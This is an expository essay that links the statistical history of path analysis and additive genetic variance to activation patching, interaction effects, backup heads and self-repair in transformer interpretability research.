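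Path analysis remained popular for studying IQ and similar traits. According to *Missing compared to what?*, Morton's group combined Burks's data with other family correlations and estimated a heritability of 0.75 for IQ, with 0.09 for the shared environment. Other geneticists preferred methods that could represent interactions. In a 1978 review of their approach, Eaves, Last and colleagues emphasised that it could handle nonadditive factors flexibly, and discussed path analysis as an option if effects are additive.

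In 1983 the mathematician Samuel Karlin, with Cameron and Chakraborty, published a long critique in the *American Journal of Human Genetics*. They questioned whether linear, additive relations were plausible for family data, whether anyone could interpret the resulting coefficients, and whether the statistical procedures were valid. They recommended instead exploring complex data with methods that assume as little as possible about the underlying model.

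Wright, who was 93, replied in the same issue. He insisted, as he had since the 1930s, that path analysis does not prove a diagram correct. Its purpose is to measure the contributions of causes in a diagram that the analyst has already accepted. This is a strong answer to Henry Niles's 1922 complaint that the method claims to discover causes. It answers the objection about additivity less well, because accepting one of Wright's diagrams also means accepting that each arrow has a constant coefficient.

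Karlin's alternative summarizes the data without assuming a model, which avoids the risk of assuming a wrong one but leaves no way to predict what would happen if a child grew up in a different home. That prediction requires some assumption about causes. An analyst could keep the arrows of the path diagram and allow their effects to depend on one another.

The psychiatrist Robert Cloninger wrote the other reply with Rao, Morton and two colleagues. Cloninger's 1980 paper, *Interpretation of intrinsic and extrinsic structural relations by path analysis*, openly states that the model assumes "a formally complete linear system". Both sides therefore agreed that the equations were linear but disagreed about how much that mattered.

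Later work on one of the group's own models, the mixed homogamy model, favours the critics on some points. The model allows spouses to resemble each other both because they come from the same social group and because people choose partners with similar traits. In *An extension of path analysis revisited*, Gimelfarb showed that the model requires some people to choose a partner purely by group and others purely by the trait, with nobody considering both. Few people would have proposed that description of marriage, and it is not obvious from the equations.

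*Path analysis under generalized marital resemblance* (McGue, Wette and colleagues, including Rao, 1989) then used simulated families to test five assumptions of the model. In the simulations, ignoring an interaction between genotype and family environment led to an overestimate of heritability, contrary to what Rao and Morton had claimed in 1974. Ignoring genetic effects on the measure of the home environment instead made the estimate of heritability too low and that of the cultural contribution too high, while their sum stayed the same. The additive model may still have been a useful approximation in many families, but researchers could no longer assume that its errors were harmless.

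### Additive variance and additive mechanisms

The best defence of additive models came from a 2008 review of genetic studies by William Hill, Michael Goddard and Peter Visscher. Additive variance is the part of genetic variance that the best weighted sum of gene variants can reproduce. Across many traits and species, they found that it typically made up more than half of the genetic variance, and often close to all of it. They knew that genes interact in biological pathways, and they tried to explain why these interactions contribute so little to the variance.

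How common the variants are explains much of the dispute. Suppose a trait follows the table for the fertilisers that burn the crop, with A and B as variants of two genes. Either variant alone raises the trait from 1 to 3, and both together leave it at 1. Each individual has only one copy of each gene, which keeps dominance out of the example, and the variants are equally common and independent.

| Share of the population with each variant | Average effect of A | Additive share of the genetic variance |
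|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.96 | 98% |
| 10% | +1.6 | 78% |
| 30% | +0.8 | 28% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | −1.6 | 78% |

When the variants are rare, hardly anyone who has A also has B, so A nearly always raises the trait. A weighted sum then works well, even though the interaction is strong enough to reverse A's effect in people who have B. When the variants have a frequency of 50%, A's two effects cancel in the average and the weighted sum explains nothing. At 90% the weighted sum works well again, but its weights have the opposite sign.

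Many real variants are rare, which is part of why Hill and colleagues expected additive variance to dominate even if the genes interact. Their conclusion matters to breeders, who mainly need the additive variance to predict how the next generation will respond to selection. Lewontin had accepted this use, and had even insisted that breeders and evolutionary biologists separate the additive part from the rest. In the example, though, the prediction would get worse if selection made both variants more common, because the average effect of A shrinks as B spreads.

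A high additive share is poor evidence about the mechanism, because in the same table the share ranges from 0% to 98% while the mechanism stays the same. In a related argument, Huang and Mackay showed in 2016 that models built around nonadditive gene action can also capture most of the genetic variance, so we cannot tell from the size of the additive component which kind of gene action is more important.

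Limiting pathway models are an example with continuous quantities. In these models, the lowest of several biological pathways sets the level of a trait. Zuk and colleagues used them in 2012 to argue that interactions could make heritability estimates from relatives too high. The basic version assumes that the pathways are independent and have the same average, variance and heritability. *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis* extends it to pathways that differ or are correlated.

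For two equal, independent pathways with normally distributed levels, the best weighted sum gives each a coefficient of 0.5 and explains 73% of the variation in the trait. A small boost to one pathway has its full effect in the half of individuals where that pathway is the lower one, and no effect in the rest. The coefficient of 0.5 is the correct average of these two cases, but no individual shows the half-sized effect that someone might infer from it.

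Later evidence has mostly supported Hill and colleagues about variance. In 2021, Hivert and colleagues analysed 70 traits in 254,679 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. On average, additive effects of common variants accounted for 20.8% of the variation in a trait, and dominance for 0.1%. The estimate for interactions between pairs of variants was 5.5%, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers thought a precise estimate would require many millions of people. Dominance in common variants therefore seems to matter little to human variation, while the contribution of epistasis remains uncertain.

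None of this resolves Lewontin's complaint about environments. Hill and colleagues studied interactions among genes, and a trait's genetic variance can be almost entirely additive in every environment even when the best genotype differs from one environment to the next.

### An effect or a share

The part of both positions that still holds is the distinction between the effect of a cause and its share of the responsibility. Suppose an individual with both variants, A and B, has a trait value of 1. Replacing A would raise the trait to 3, so A's effect in this individual is −2. Across a population in which 10% have B, the average effect of A is +1.6. The two effects have opposite signs, but both are exact, and they don't conflict because one concerns an individual and the other a population.

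The question of how much of this individual's trait is due to A has no comparable answer. Replacing either variant alone changes the trait by 2, and replacing both changes nothing. A convention such as the Shapley value still assigns each variant a share, which may be useful for accounting, but the shares do not predict the effect of replacing A.

Fisher's methods can estimate the average effect for a stated population. Hogben and Lewontin were right that this estimate is not a share of causation and may not hold under other conditions. Similarly, a researcher can remove a head from a neural network and measure the change on one prompt, or average the change over a stated set of prompts. To say that the head is responsible for 40% of the output, the researcher would also have to show that its effect does not depend on what the other components do.

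## Interaction and backup among a network's components

Researchers can change a network's components in any combination, so they can test whether one component's effect depends on the others. To interpret the results, they need definitions of direct and indirect effects that still work when no arrow has a constant coefficient.

### Effects without coefficients

Robins and Greenland proposed definitions of direct and indirect effects in 1992. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, formalised them for causal diagrams and so extended path analysis to nonlinear models. Analysts could already isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables constant, but Pearl pointed out that this method cannot isolate an indirect effect in a nonlinear model.

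*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie that shows the difficulty. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and the activated proteins then attack a disease together. Neither works without the other. Let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

| Y | Proteins inactive | Proteins active |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 |

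Y(a,b) is the outcome, where a is 1 if the patient gets the drug and b is 1 if the proteins are active, and each is 0 otherwise. The total effect of the drug is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 1. For the direct effect, we give the drug but keep the proteins as they would have been without it, so the effect is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 0. For the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but put the proteins in the state the drug would have produced, so the effect is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 0. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug cures the patient.

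What is missing is the interaction:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 1

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele divided the total effect into the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and this interaction. If all the equations are linear, the interaction is zero and the pure indirect effect is the familiar sum of products of coefficients.

We could instead hold the proteins at a fixed level, but the direct effect would then be 0 at the inactive level and 1 at the active one. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out VanderWeele's later four-way division, which includes this "controlled" direct effect and a term that corrects for the chosen level. The interaction that arises because the drug changes the proteins is 1 whichever level we choose.

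Some statisticians dislike definitions that depend on a mixed state, such as a patient who has not taken the drug but whose proteins behave as if the patient had. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids such states, so that future randomised trials can test its claims. Researchers who study neural networks have less reason to worry, because they can create the mixed state with activation patching.

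### AND gates and OR gates

The drug and the proteins form an AND gate, which needs both inputs, whereas an OR gate needs only one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses these two gates to explain why noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose inputs A and B are both 1 on the normal prompt and both 0 on the altered one.

| Change in the gate's output | AND | OR |
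|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | −1 | 0 |
| Noising A and B | −1 | −1 |
| Denoising A alone | 0 | +1 |
| Denoising A and B | +1 | +1 |

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. A researcher who uses only one of these methods will therefore miss some of the components that matter, however accurate the measurements are.

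Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words raises the logit of "Prize". Noising the head breaks the behaviour. In a run on two random words, denoising only the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising only the neuron does restore it, because the neuron's normal value already reflects both words.

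Backup heads resemble the inputs of an OR gate, so searches based on noising tend to leave them out. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Hang Chen and others (2025) recover such paths by combining noising and denoising.

### Attention as a product of two inputs

AND gates are common in transformers because attention multiplies two inputs. For example, when a model continues "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan", an induction head at the final "N" forms a query from the residual stream there. The attention score for each earlier position is the product of this query and that position's key. The key at "athan" matches the query well because an earlier head has recorded there that the previous token was "N".

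If we describe both positions by their active features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight for that pair)

Suppose that only one pair of features matters here, "the current token is N" and "the previous token was N". Both have an activation of 1 and the pair's weight is 2, so the score for "athan" is 2. If only one other position competes, with a score of 0, the head gives "athan" 88% of its attention. Removing either feature, or both, lowers the score to 0 and the attention to 50%. Each feature therefore appears responsible for the whole 38-point drop, so adding the two effects counts it twice.

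Dividing the score of 2 between the query and the key would be as arbitrary as dividing the extra wheat between two fertilisers. It is better to credit the pair. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. This helps explain the attention patterns, which ordinary attribution graphs freeze and leave unexplained.

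The explanation gets longer, though, because one score could have about 55,000 feature pairs if each position has 235 active features, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder. The attention a position gets also depends on the scores of other positions. If the other position had a score of 2 as well, "athan" would get only 50% of the attention even with both features intact. The head multiplies its attention by the information it copies, so a change in attention matters only if there is something useful to copy.

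### The recanting witness

A component can also interact with the paths that bypass it. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when an experiment can reveal the effect along a chosen path. The structure that prevents this is called a recanting witness.

Suppose a new job causes stress, and stress raises blood pressure both directly and by leading people to smoke. To isolate the effect that runs from job to stress to smoking to blood pressure, a person would have to smoke as if the job had made them stressed, while their stress directly affected their blood pressure as if they had never taken the job. Stress is called the recanting witness because it would have to take one value on the first path and a different value on the second. No experiment that only assigns jobs, stress levels or smoking can arrange this for one person.

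Every component in a transformer is in a similar position because of its bypass. The residual stream before a head affects the output both through the head and around it. Other heads in the same layer are also part of the bypass, because they read the same stream and add to it in parallel. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream alone, at least in models that run the MLP after the heads.

The original difficulty disappears in a network, because a researcher can save the head's output from one prompt and insert it into a run on another, which gives the head and its bypass different versions of the residual stream. The researcher can then calculate the output for this mixed state, but can't assume that the two contributions add, because later layers combine them nonlinearly.

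### What noising and denoising measure

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that noising and denoising measure different effects. Write Y(1,0) for the output when the rest of the model runs on the normal prompt and the component has its value from the altered prompt. Then

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = pure indirect effect

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = pure indirect effect + interaction

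The second line follows from adding the interaction formula to the first line and cancelling terms. (Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising effect, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use that name for the noising effect.)

They measured both for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences of the Mary and John type. The altered prompts replaced all the names, so no name occurred twice. The table shows the average effects on the logit difference between the correct and wrong names, with each head's rank among all 144.

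| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

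Head 9.9 adds 2.575 when nothing else in the run favours "Mary", but removing it from the normal run subtracts only 0.294. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case. Inserting its normal output into the altered run helps a lot, yet removing it from the normal run improves the answer. The noising ranks are useful for deciding which heads to delete, and the denoising ranks for finding heads that can supply the name.

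Head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It steers the name movers away from "John", which matters a great deal in the normal run. In the altered run, restoring head 8.6 has no effect because there is no "Mary" for the name movers to attend to instead. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads also score low under denoising, although the circuit depends on them.

These are averages, and the pure indirect effect varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the effect's standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

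### When the interaction is small

Three things limit the size of the interaction. They are how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far its bypass moves, and how curved the rest of the network is in between. Let δ<sub>M</sub> be the change in the component's output and δ<sub>B</sub> the change in the bypass, both lists of numbers, and let H be the average matrix of second derivatives of the output over the region between the runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

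interaction = δ<sub>M</sub><sup>T</sup> H δ<sub>B</sub>

and therefore that

|interaction| ≤ length of δ<sub>M</sub> × length of δ<sub>B</sub> × greatest curvature

Suppose everything is one-dimensional and the later layers compute z + z², where z is the sum of the component's output and the bypass, and both start at 0. Raising either alone to 1 adds 2 to the output. Raising both adds 6, so the interaction is 2, a third of the total. If they rise only to 0.1, each alone adds 0.11 and both together add 0.24, so the interaction is 0.02, a twelfth of the total. As the changes get smaller, the interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects.

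This broadly fits how well the noising and denoising rankings agree on different tasks.

| Task | Model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | The names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | The starting year changes to 01 | 0.513 |
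| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | All the names change | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 medium | All the names change | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | The starting year changes to 01 | 0.10 |

Similar prompts tend to give similar rankings, though on the gender bias task the rankings differ considerably even when only one word changes. The correlations were also lower in larger models, so a result that holds in both directions in GPT-2 small may not do so in a larger model, even on the same task.

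Some popular tests of circuit-finding methods contain hardly any interaction. Researchers build them with Tracr, a program that compiles hand-written code into a small transformer, so they know the correct circuit in advance. Of 129 such transformers, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component and input tested. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component and its bypass therefore interact only if some operation combines what they carry, for example by comparing two counts. A method can do well on these transformers without being tested on the kind of interaction found in GPT-2 small.

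### Removing several components

Even when every equation is linear, the effects of removing components one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. In the earlier example with X, M1, M2 and Y, removing M1 lowers Y by 0.208 and removing M2 lowers it by 0.108, for a total of 0.316, but removing both lowers Y by 0.508. The difference of 0.192 is the size of the negative path that runs through both components. Removing either one also removes this path, which offsets part of the loss, so adding the two separate effects counts the offset twice, although it occurs only once when both are removed.

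Vaidyanathan and colleagues call such a difference a cross-interaction. It is positive when removing both components together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, and negative when it does less. A helpful path through both components makes it negative, because the sum includes the loss of that path twice. All 36 cross-interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that send them information about the repeated name were negative, and such shared paths probably explain much of this pattern.

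On sentences about years, the second and third MLPs in GPT-2 small each partly make up for the loss of the other. Removing the second lowers the score by 0.374, and removing the third lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Testing them separately therefore understates how important they are together.

Large groups can interact even more strongly. Patching all 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is patched. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness by removing everything outside it, which measures the 1.44 but cannot show that the same heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit stops working.

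### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later ones often partly compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in that score.

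Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the study of self-repair from whole layers to single heads and from factual statements to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In path analysis, this is an indirect effect with the opposite sign to the direct one. Such an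 effect can occur even when no other component has replaced the removed one's function. For example, if an attention layer adds 5 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 40% of that contribution, removing the layer lowers the logit by 3 rather than 5.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than compensated for the lost effect, and the prediction improved when the head was removed. A rule such as "later components make up for 70% of any loss" would therefore not hold for individual heads.

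Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head often makes the final residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow slightly. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's direct effect seems to have been repaired, though no other component has changed its output. Attribution graphs freeze the normalisation, so they would not show this.

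Newer models may also have a form of self-repair that GPT-2 small lacks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers made a layer's contribution stronger or weaker, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

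These corrections occur on nearly every token in ordinary runs, not only after someone removes a component. If the next layer routinely cancels part of a layer's output, that layer's direct effect overstates its final contribution. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so GPT-2's Mary and John circuit is a poor guide to how common these corrections are in other models.

### Autonomy

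Structural equation modelling assumes that an analyst can change one equation and leave the others intact, a property called autonomy. If a government taxes snacks, for example, people may eat fewer of them, but each snack should still add the same amount to a person's weight. The assumption would fail if manufacturers responded to the tax by making each snack larger.

As McGrath and colleagues explain, an intervention replaces one component's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. A backup head that becomes active after an ablation has the same weights as before and produces a different output because its input has changed. This is not a failure of autonomy, which holds in a neural network until someone retrains it. That is a stronger guarantee than social scientists usually have.

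The guarantee covers the network's functions, not the coefficients researchers use to summarise them. An edge weight in an attribution graph describes an attention head with its attention pattern frozen. If removing an earlier component makes the head attend elsewhere, that edge weight no longer applies, even though the head still computes the same function.

### Identifying backups

In principle, no score based on a component's activity, slope and individual ablation in the normal run can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a case where both look identical until the primary component fails. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary components:

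growth = size of effect with the primaries removed − size of effect with the primaries present

The test used the Mary and John circuit, with the three name movers as the primaries. Removing these three heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The growth score ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

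The improvement depended on which heads Gong and colleagues removed. When they removed other groups of three that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also checked that the selected heads caused the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.90.

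Someone must name the primary components before the method can find the rest of a circuit. The evidence for the method is also weaker outside this example. The growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the eight backups individually and found that they behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues had described four of them as similar to name movers. All four have negative interactions with the rest of the model, which might suggest that they are spare copies. If so, each should matter more once the name movers are removed.

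| Head | Similar to a name mover? | Effect with name movers present | Change when they are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | 0.60 |

Three of the four heads that already acted like name movers hardly change when the name movers are removed. The largest change is in head 11.2, which hurts the answer in the intact model but helps after the removal. This head accounts for more than half of the combined change of about 1.06. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup heads because their direct effects exceeded a threshold after the name movers were removed. Their label "backup" therefore covers heads that already did similar work, heads that start to help, and one that reverses its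 effect.

### Preemption and witnesses

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect before another can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it instead. By a simple counterfactual test, her throw made no difference, although it clearly broke the bottle.

One remedy is to hold a later fact fixed, such as Billy's rock not hitting the bottle. If we keep that fact and imagine that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle does not break. Researchers on causation call the fact held fixed a witness, a term unrelated to "recanting witness."

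In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to neural networks. When they patch a component, they pin some later components to their original values so that those components cannot compensate. Since they don't know in advance which ones to pin, they average over many random choices. For the Mary and John task, this reverses the ranking of the two groups.

| Group | Ordinary noising effect | Effect with witnesses |
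|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The second column fits the intuition that the name movers produced the answer and the backups contributed little. But the more components we pin, the closer the result comes to a direct effect. There is good reason to prefer the figure of 1.16 for explaining the original answer, but 0.14 is the better guide to what happens if an engineer deletes the name movers, because the backups won't be pinned in the edited model.

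The researchers also built JuntaLearner, a circuit-finding method that draws random sets of components, patches each set as a whole, and gradually favours the components in the sets that matter most. Across 15 combinations of model and task, it did only slightly better than noising heads one at a time, averaging 0.65 against 0.64 on a score for how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. On Llama-3.1-8B its advantage was clearer, and it took at most 16 minutes per task, compared with up to 97 for exact noising.

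The gain came mainly from starting with large sets and narrowing them down, which improved results on all three models. Witnesses contributed little. Pinning all the eligible components lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it helped find circuits that were more specific to one task but lowered the other two scores. Pinning a backup may add little because patching it in the same set as the primary component already reveals their joint effect.

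### Interaction as a measurement

Vaidyanathan and colleagues want to keep interaction in activation patching. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that a term often treated as a nuisance can carry useful information. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* provides a medical example. Smoking may raise the risk of stroke partly by widening the venules, which are small veins. If this is pure mediation, wide venules are dangerous for anyone, but if it is interaction, they are dangerous only for smokers, and a doctor has less reason to worry about them in a nonsmoker.

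In GPT-2 small, the interaction is negative for the name movers and positive for the S-inhibition and induction heads, but its sign alone doesn't identify a head's role. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, even though the induction heads support the correct answer and the negative name movers oppose it. Negative interactions also didn't distinguish which of the four similar backups respond to the loss of the name movers. The researchers could recognise these differences because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the circuit by removing whole groups of heads.

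The interaction is small when the two prompts are similar, which is a good reason to trust a single patching score on a task such as subject-verb agreement. But similar prompts can also hide components. When "Mary" and "John" only swap roles, both prompts still contain a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when all the names change. The interaction is smaller partly because the comparison no longer tests whether the model notices the repetition.

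Measuring a component's effect by both noising and denoising takes only about twice as much compute as using one of them. If the two results agree, a researcher can reasonably treat the component's effect as independent of its bypass for that pair of prompts. If they disagree, the next step is to remove components in groups. GPT-2 small has a manageable 10,296 pairs of heads but 487,344 groups of three, so the researcher still needs a hypothesis about which heads do similar work to choose which groups to try.

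## Choosing the diagram and dropping weak paths

Path analysis also requires a hypothesis about how the parts fit together before any calculation, and the method's first critic attacked this requirement. In 1922, Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University published a reply to Wright's first full account of path coefficients. He found the mathematics "apparently faultless" but rejected the idea that an analyst could know in advance how several variables act on one another and draw this as "a comparatively simple graphic system".

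Wright answered in 1923 that he had never made "the preposterous claim" that his theory could deduce causes from correlations. The method combines the analyst's causal knowledge with correlations from the data. An analyst who is unsure about the causes can still use it to work out what a particular hypothesis implies. Niles replied that the mathematics was sound once one granted the assumptions, "but I do not grant them", and Wright rested his case in a postscript. Denis and Legerski quote both men at length, along with Meehl and Waller's judgement in 2002 that the disagreement still seemed about as great as in the 1920s.

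Wright described his method correctly, but he didn't address how often anyone has a hypothesis worth working out. He could base his hypotheses about guinea pigs on Mendel's laws. Burks, whose IQ data he later reanalysed, used path analysis herself in 1928 and warned in a footnote that we rarely have actual knowledge of causal relations.

### Freedman and the Scottish schoolboys

In *As Others See Us*, Freedman (1987) renewed the attack on path models, which social scientists had been using for twenty years. Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, took his title and his example from a book by Keith Hope that compared social mobility in Scotland and the United States. The Scottish data followed nearly 600 boys from 1947, when they were 11, until 1964. In Hope's diagram, a boy's IQ and his father's occupation affect his education, and all three affect his eventual job. Hope concluded that Scotland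 was more meritocratic because, by his calculation, IQ mattered more than four times as much as the father's occupation for a Scottish boy's education, but only twice as much for an American's.

Freedman objected that the arrows, the linear equations and the behaviour of the residuals were all "inputs to the statistical analysis rather than outputs". He searched Hope's chapter for a reason to believe them and found only a few sentences, in which Hope wrote that boys bring cleverness, character and class to the social system, and that he had left out character because he lacked comparable data.

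The measures of education were also a problem. Hope used years completed in the United States and school track in Scotland, where the top tracks differed partly in whether the boy had finished the course. The Scottish measure therefore reflected the boy's ability and persistence as well as his schooling. Freedman imagined an extreme case in which the "education" variable was a second IQ test. The computer would still produce a coefficient for the arrow from education to occupation, but it would not measure the effect of schooling.

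In an earlier article, Hope used a similar diagram with two more variables, personality and qualifications. There, the direct effect of education on occupation was 0.23 instead of 0.47. The drop doesn't prove that 0.47 was wrong, because if schooling leads to qualifications and qualifications lead to jobs, adding qualifications should move part of the effect from the direct path to an indirect one. But a reader who sees only one of the diagrams could easily mistake its coefficient for a fact about schools that doesn't depend on which variables were included.

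Freedman's example of a good use of linear equations was Gauss's search for the asteroid Ceres, which astronomers had lost when it passed too close to the sun. Gauss knew from Newton's mechanics which variables mattered and how they were related, and astronomers found Ceres where he had predicted. Freedman thought social science had no comparable theory for Hope to use. He did accept some simpler findings, such as that IQ, education and the father's occupation together left about 70% of the variation in sons' occupations unexplained in both countries. He found this interesting and thought the problems with the diagram didn't affect it much.

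The journal published replies in the same issue. Bengt Muthén, a specialist in such models, argued that better methodological training would make path analysis more credible. The statistician David Rogosa supported Freedman. Training would help analysts notice that a school track is a poor measure of schooling, but it wouldn't give them the missing theory.

### Different arrows with the same fit

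The data sometimes show that a diagram is wrong, but different diagrams can also imply exactly the same correlations. Statisticians call these equivalent models. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between exercise and sleep, 0.5 between sleep and mood, and 0.3 between exercise and mood.

| Diagram | Implied correlation of exercise and mood | Effect of exercise on mood | Effect of sleep on mood |
|---|---|---|---|
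| Exercise → sleep → mood | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Exercise ← sleep → mood | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exercise ← sleep ← mood | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise → sleep ← mood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst can use the data to rule out the last diagram but not to choose among the other three, however many people they survey. Someone deciding whether to exercise more to improve their mood would need to know which of the three is right. They could find out by running an experiment or by learning which change came first.

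A more basic problem is that Hope's diagram can fit any correlations among its four variables perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for it. Four variables have six correlations, and the diagram has six numbers to adjust: five path coefficients and the correlation between IQ and the father's occupation. The fit would still be perfect if we reversed the arrow between education and occupation. We reject that version because we know, independently of the correlations, that boys go to school before they take a job.

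### What remains to choose in a network

In a neural network, the architecture fixes the direction of every arrow, so researchers don't have to decide whether layer 3 affects layer 9 or the reverse. With activation patching, they can also hold a component fixed while its input changes. Freedman considered this kind of intervention self-contradictory. In Hope's diagram, the direct effect of IQ is the change in a boy's occupation when his IQ rises and his education stays fixed, but the diagram also implies that a higher IQ changes his education.

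Researchers still choose the nodes, and a node's name can mislead them much as "education" might have misled Hope's readers. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features even in arithmetic, where they could check every two-digit problem. For example, they mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say during" feature was active on only some of them. These features tended to be more specific in larger transcoders. A researcher who wants one node for "say during" has to create it by grouping features.

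The choice of replacement model changes the paths. On one prompt, the average path length from input to output was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On another prompt, the two kinds of transcoder had nearly the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but the share of influence that traced back to the prompt, rather than ending at an error node, was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the per-layer ones.

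Freezing the attention patterns also removes arrows from the diagram. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph for its answer, "B", leads back to a feature active on tokens after "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. Further investigation found three features that respond to correct answers and play a crucial role, probably by influencing where the model attends.

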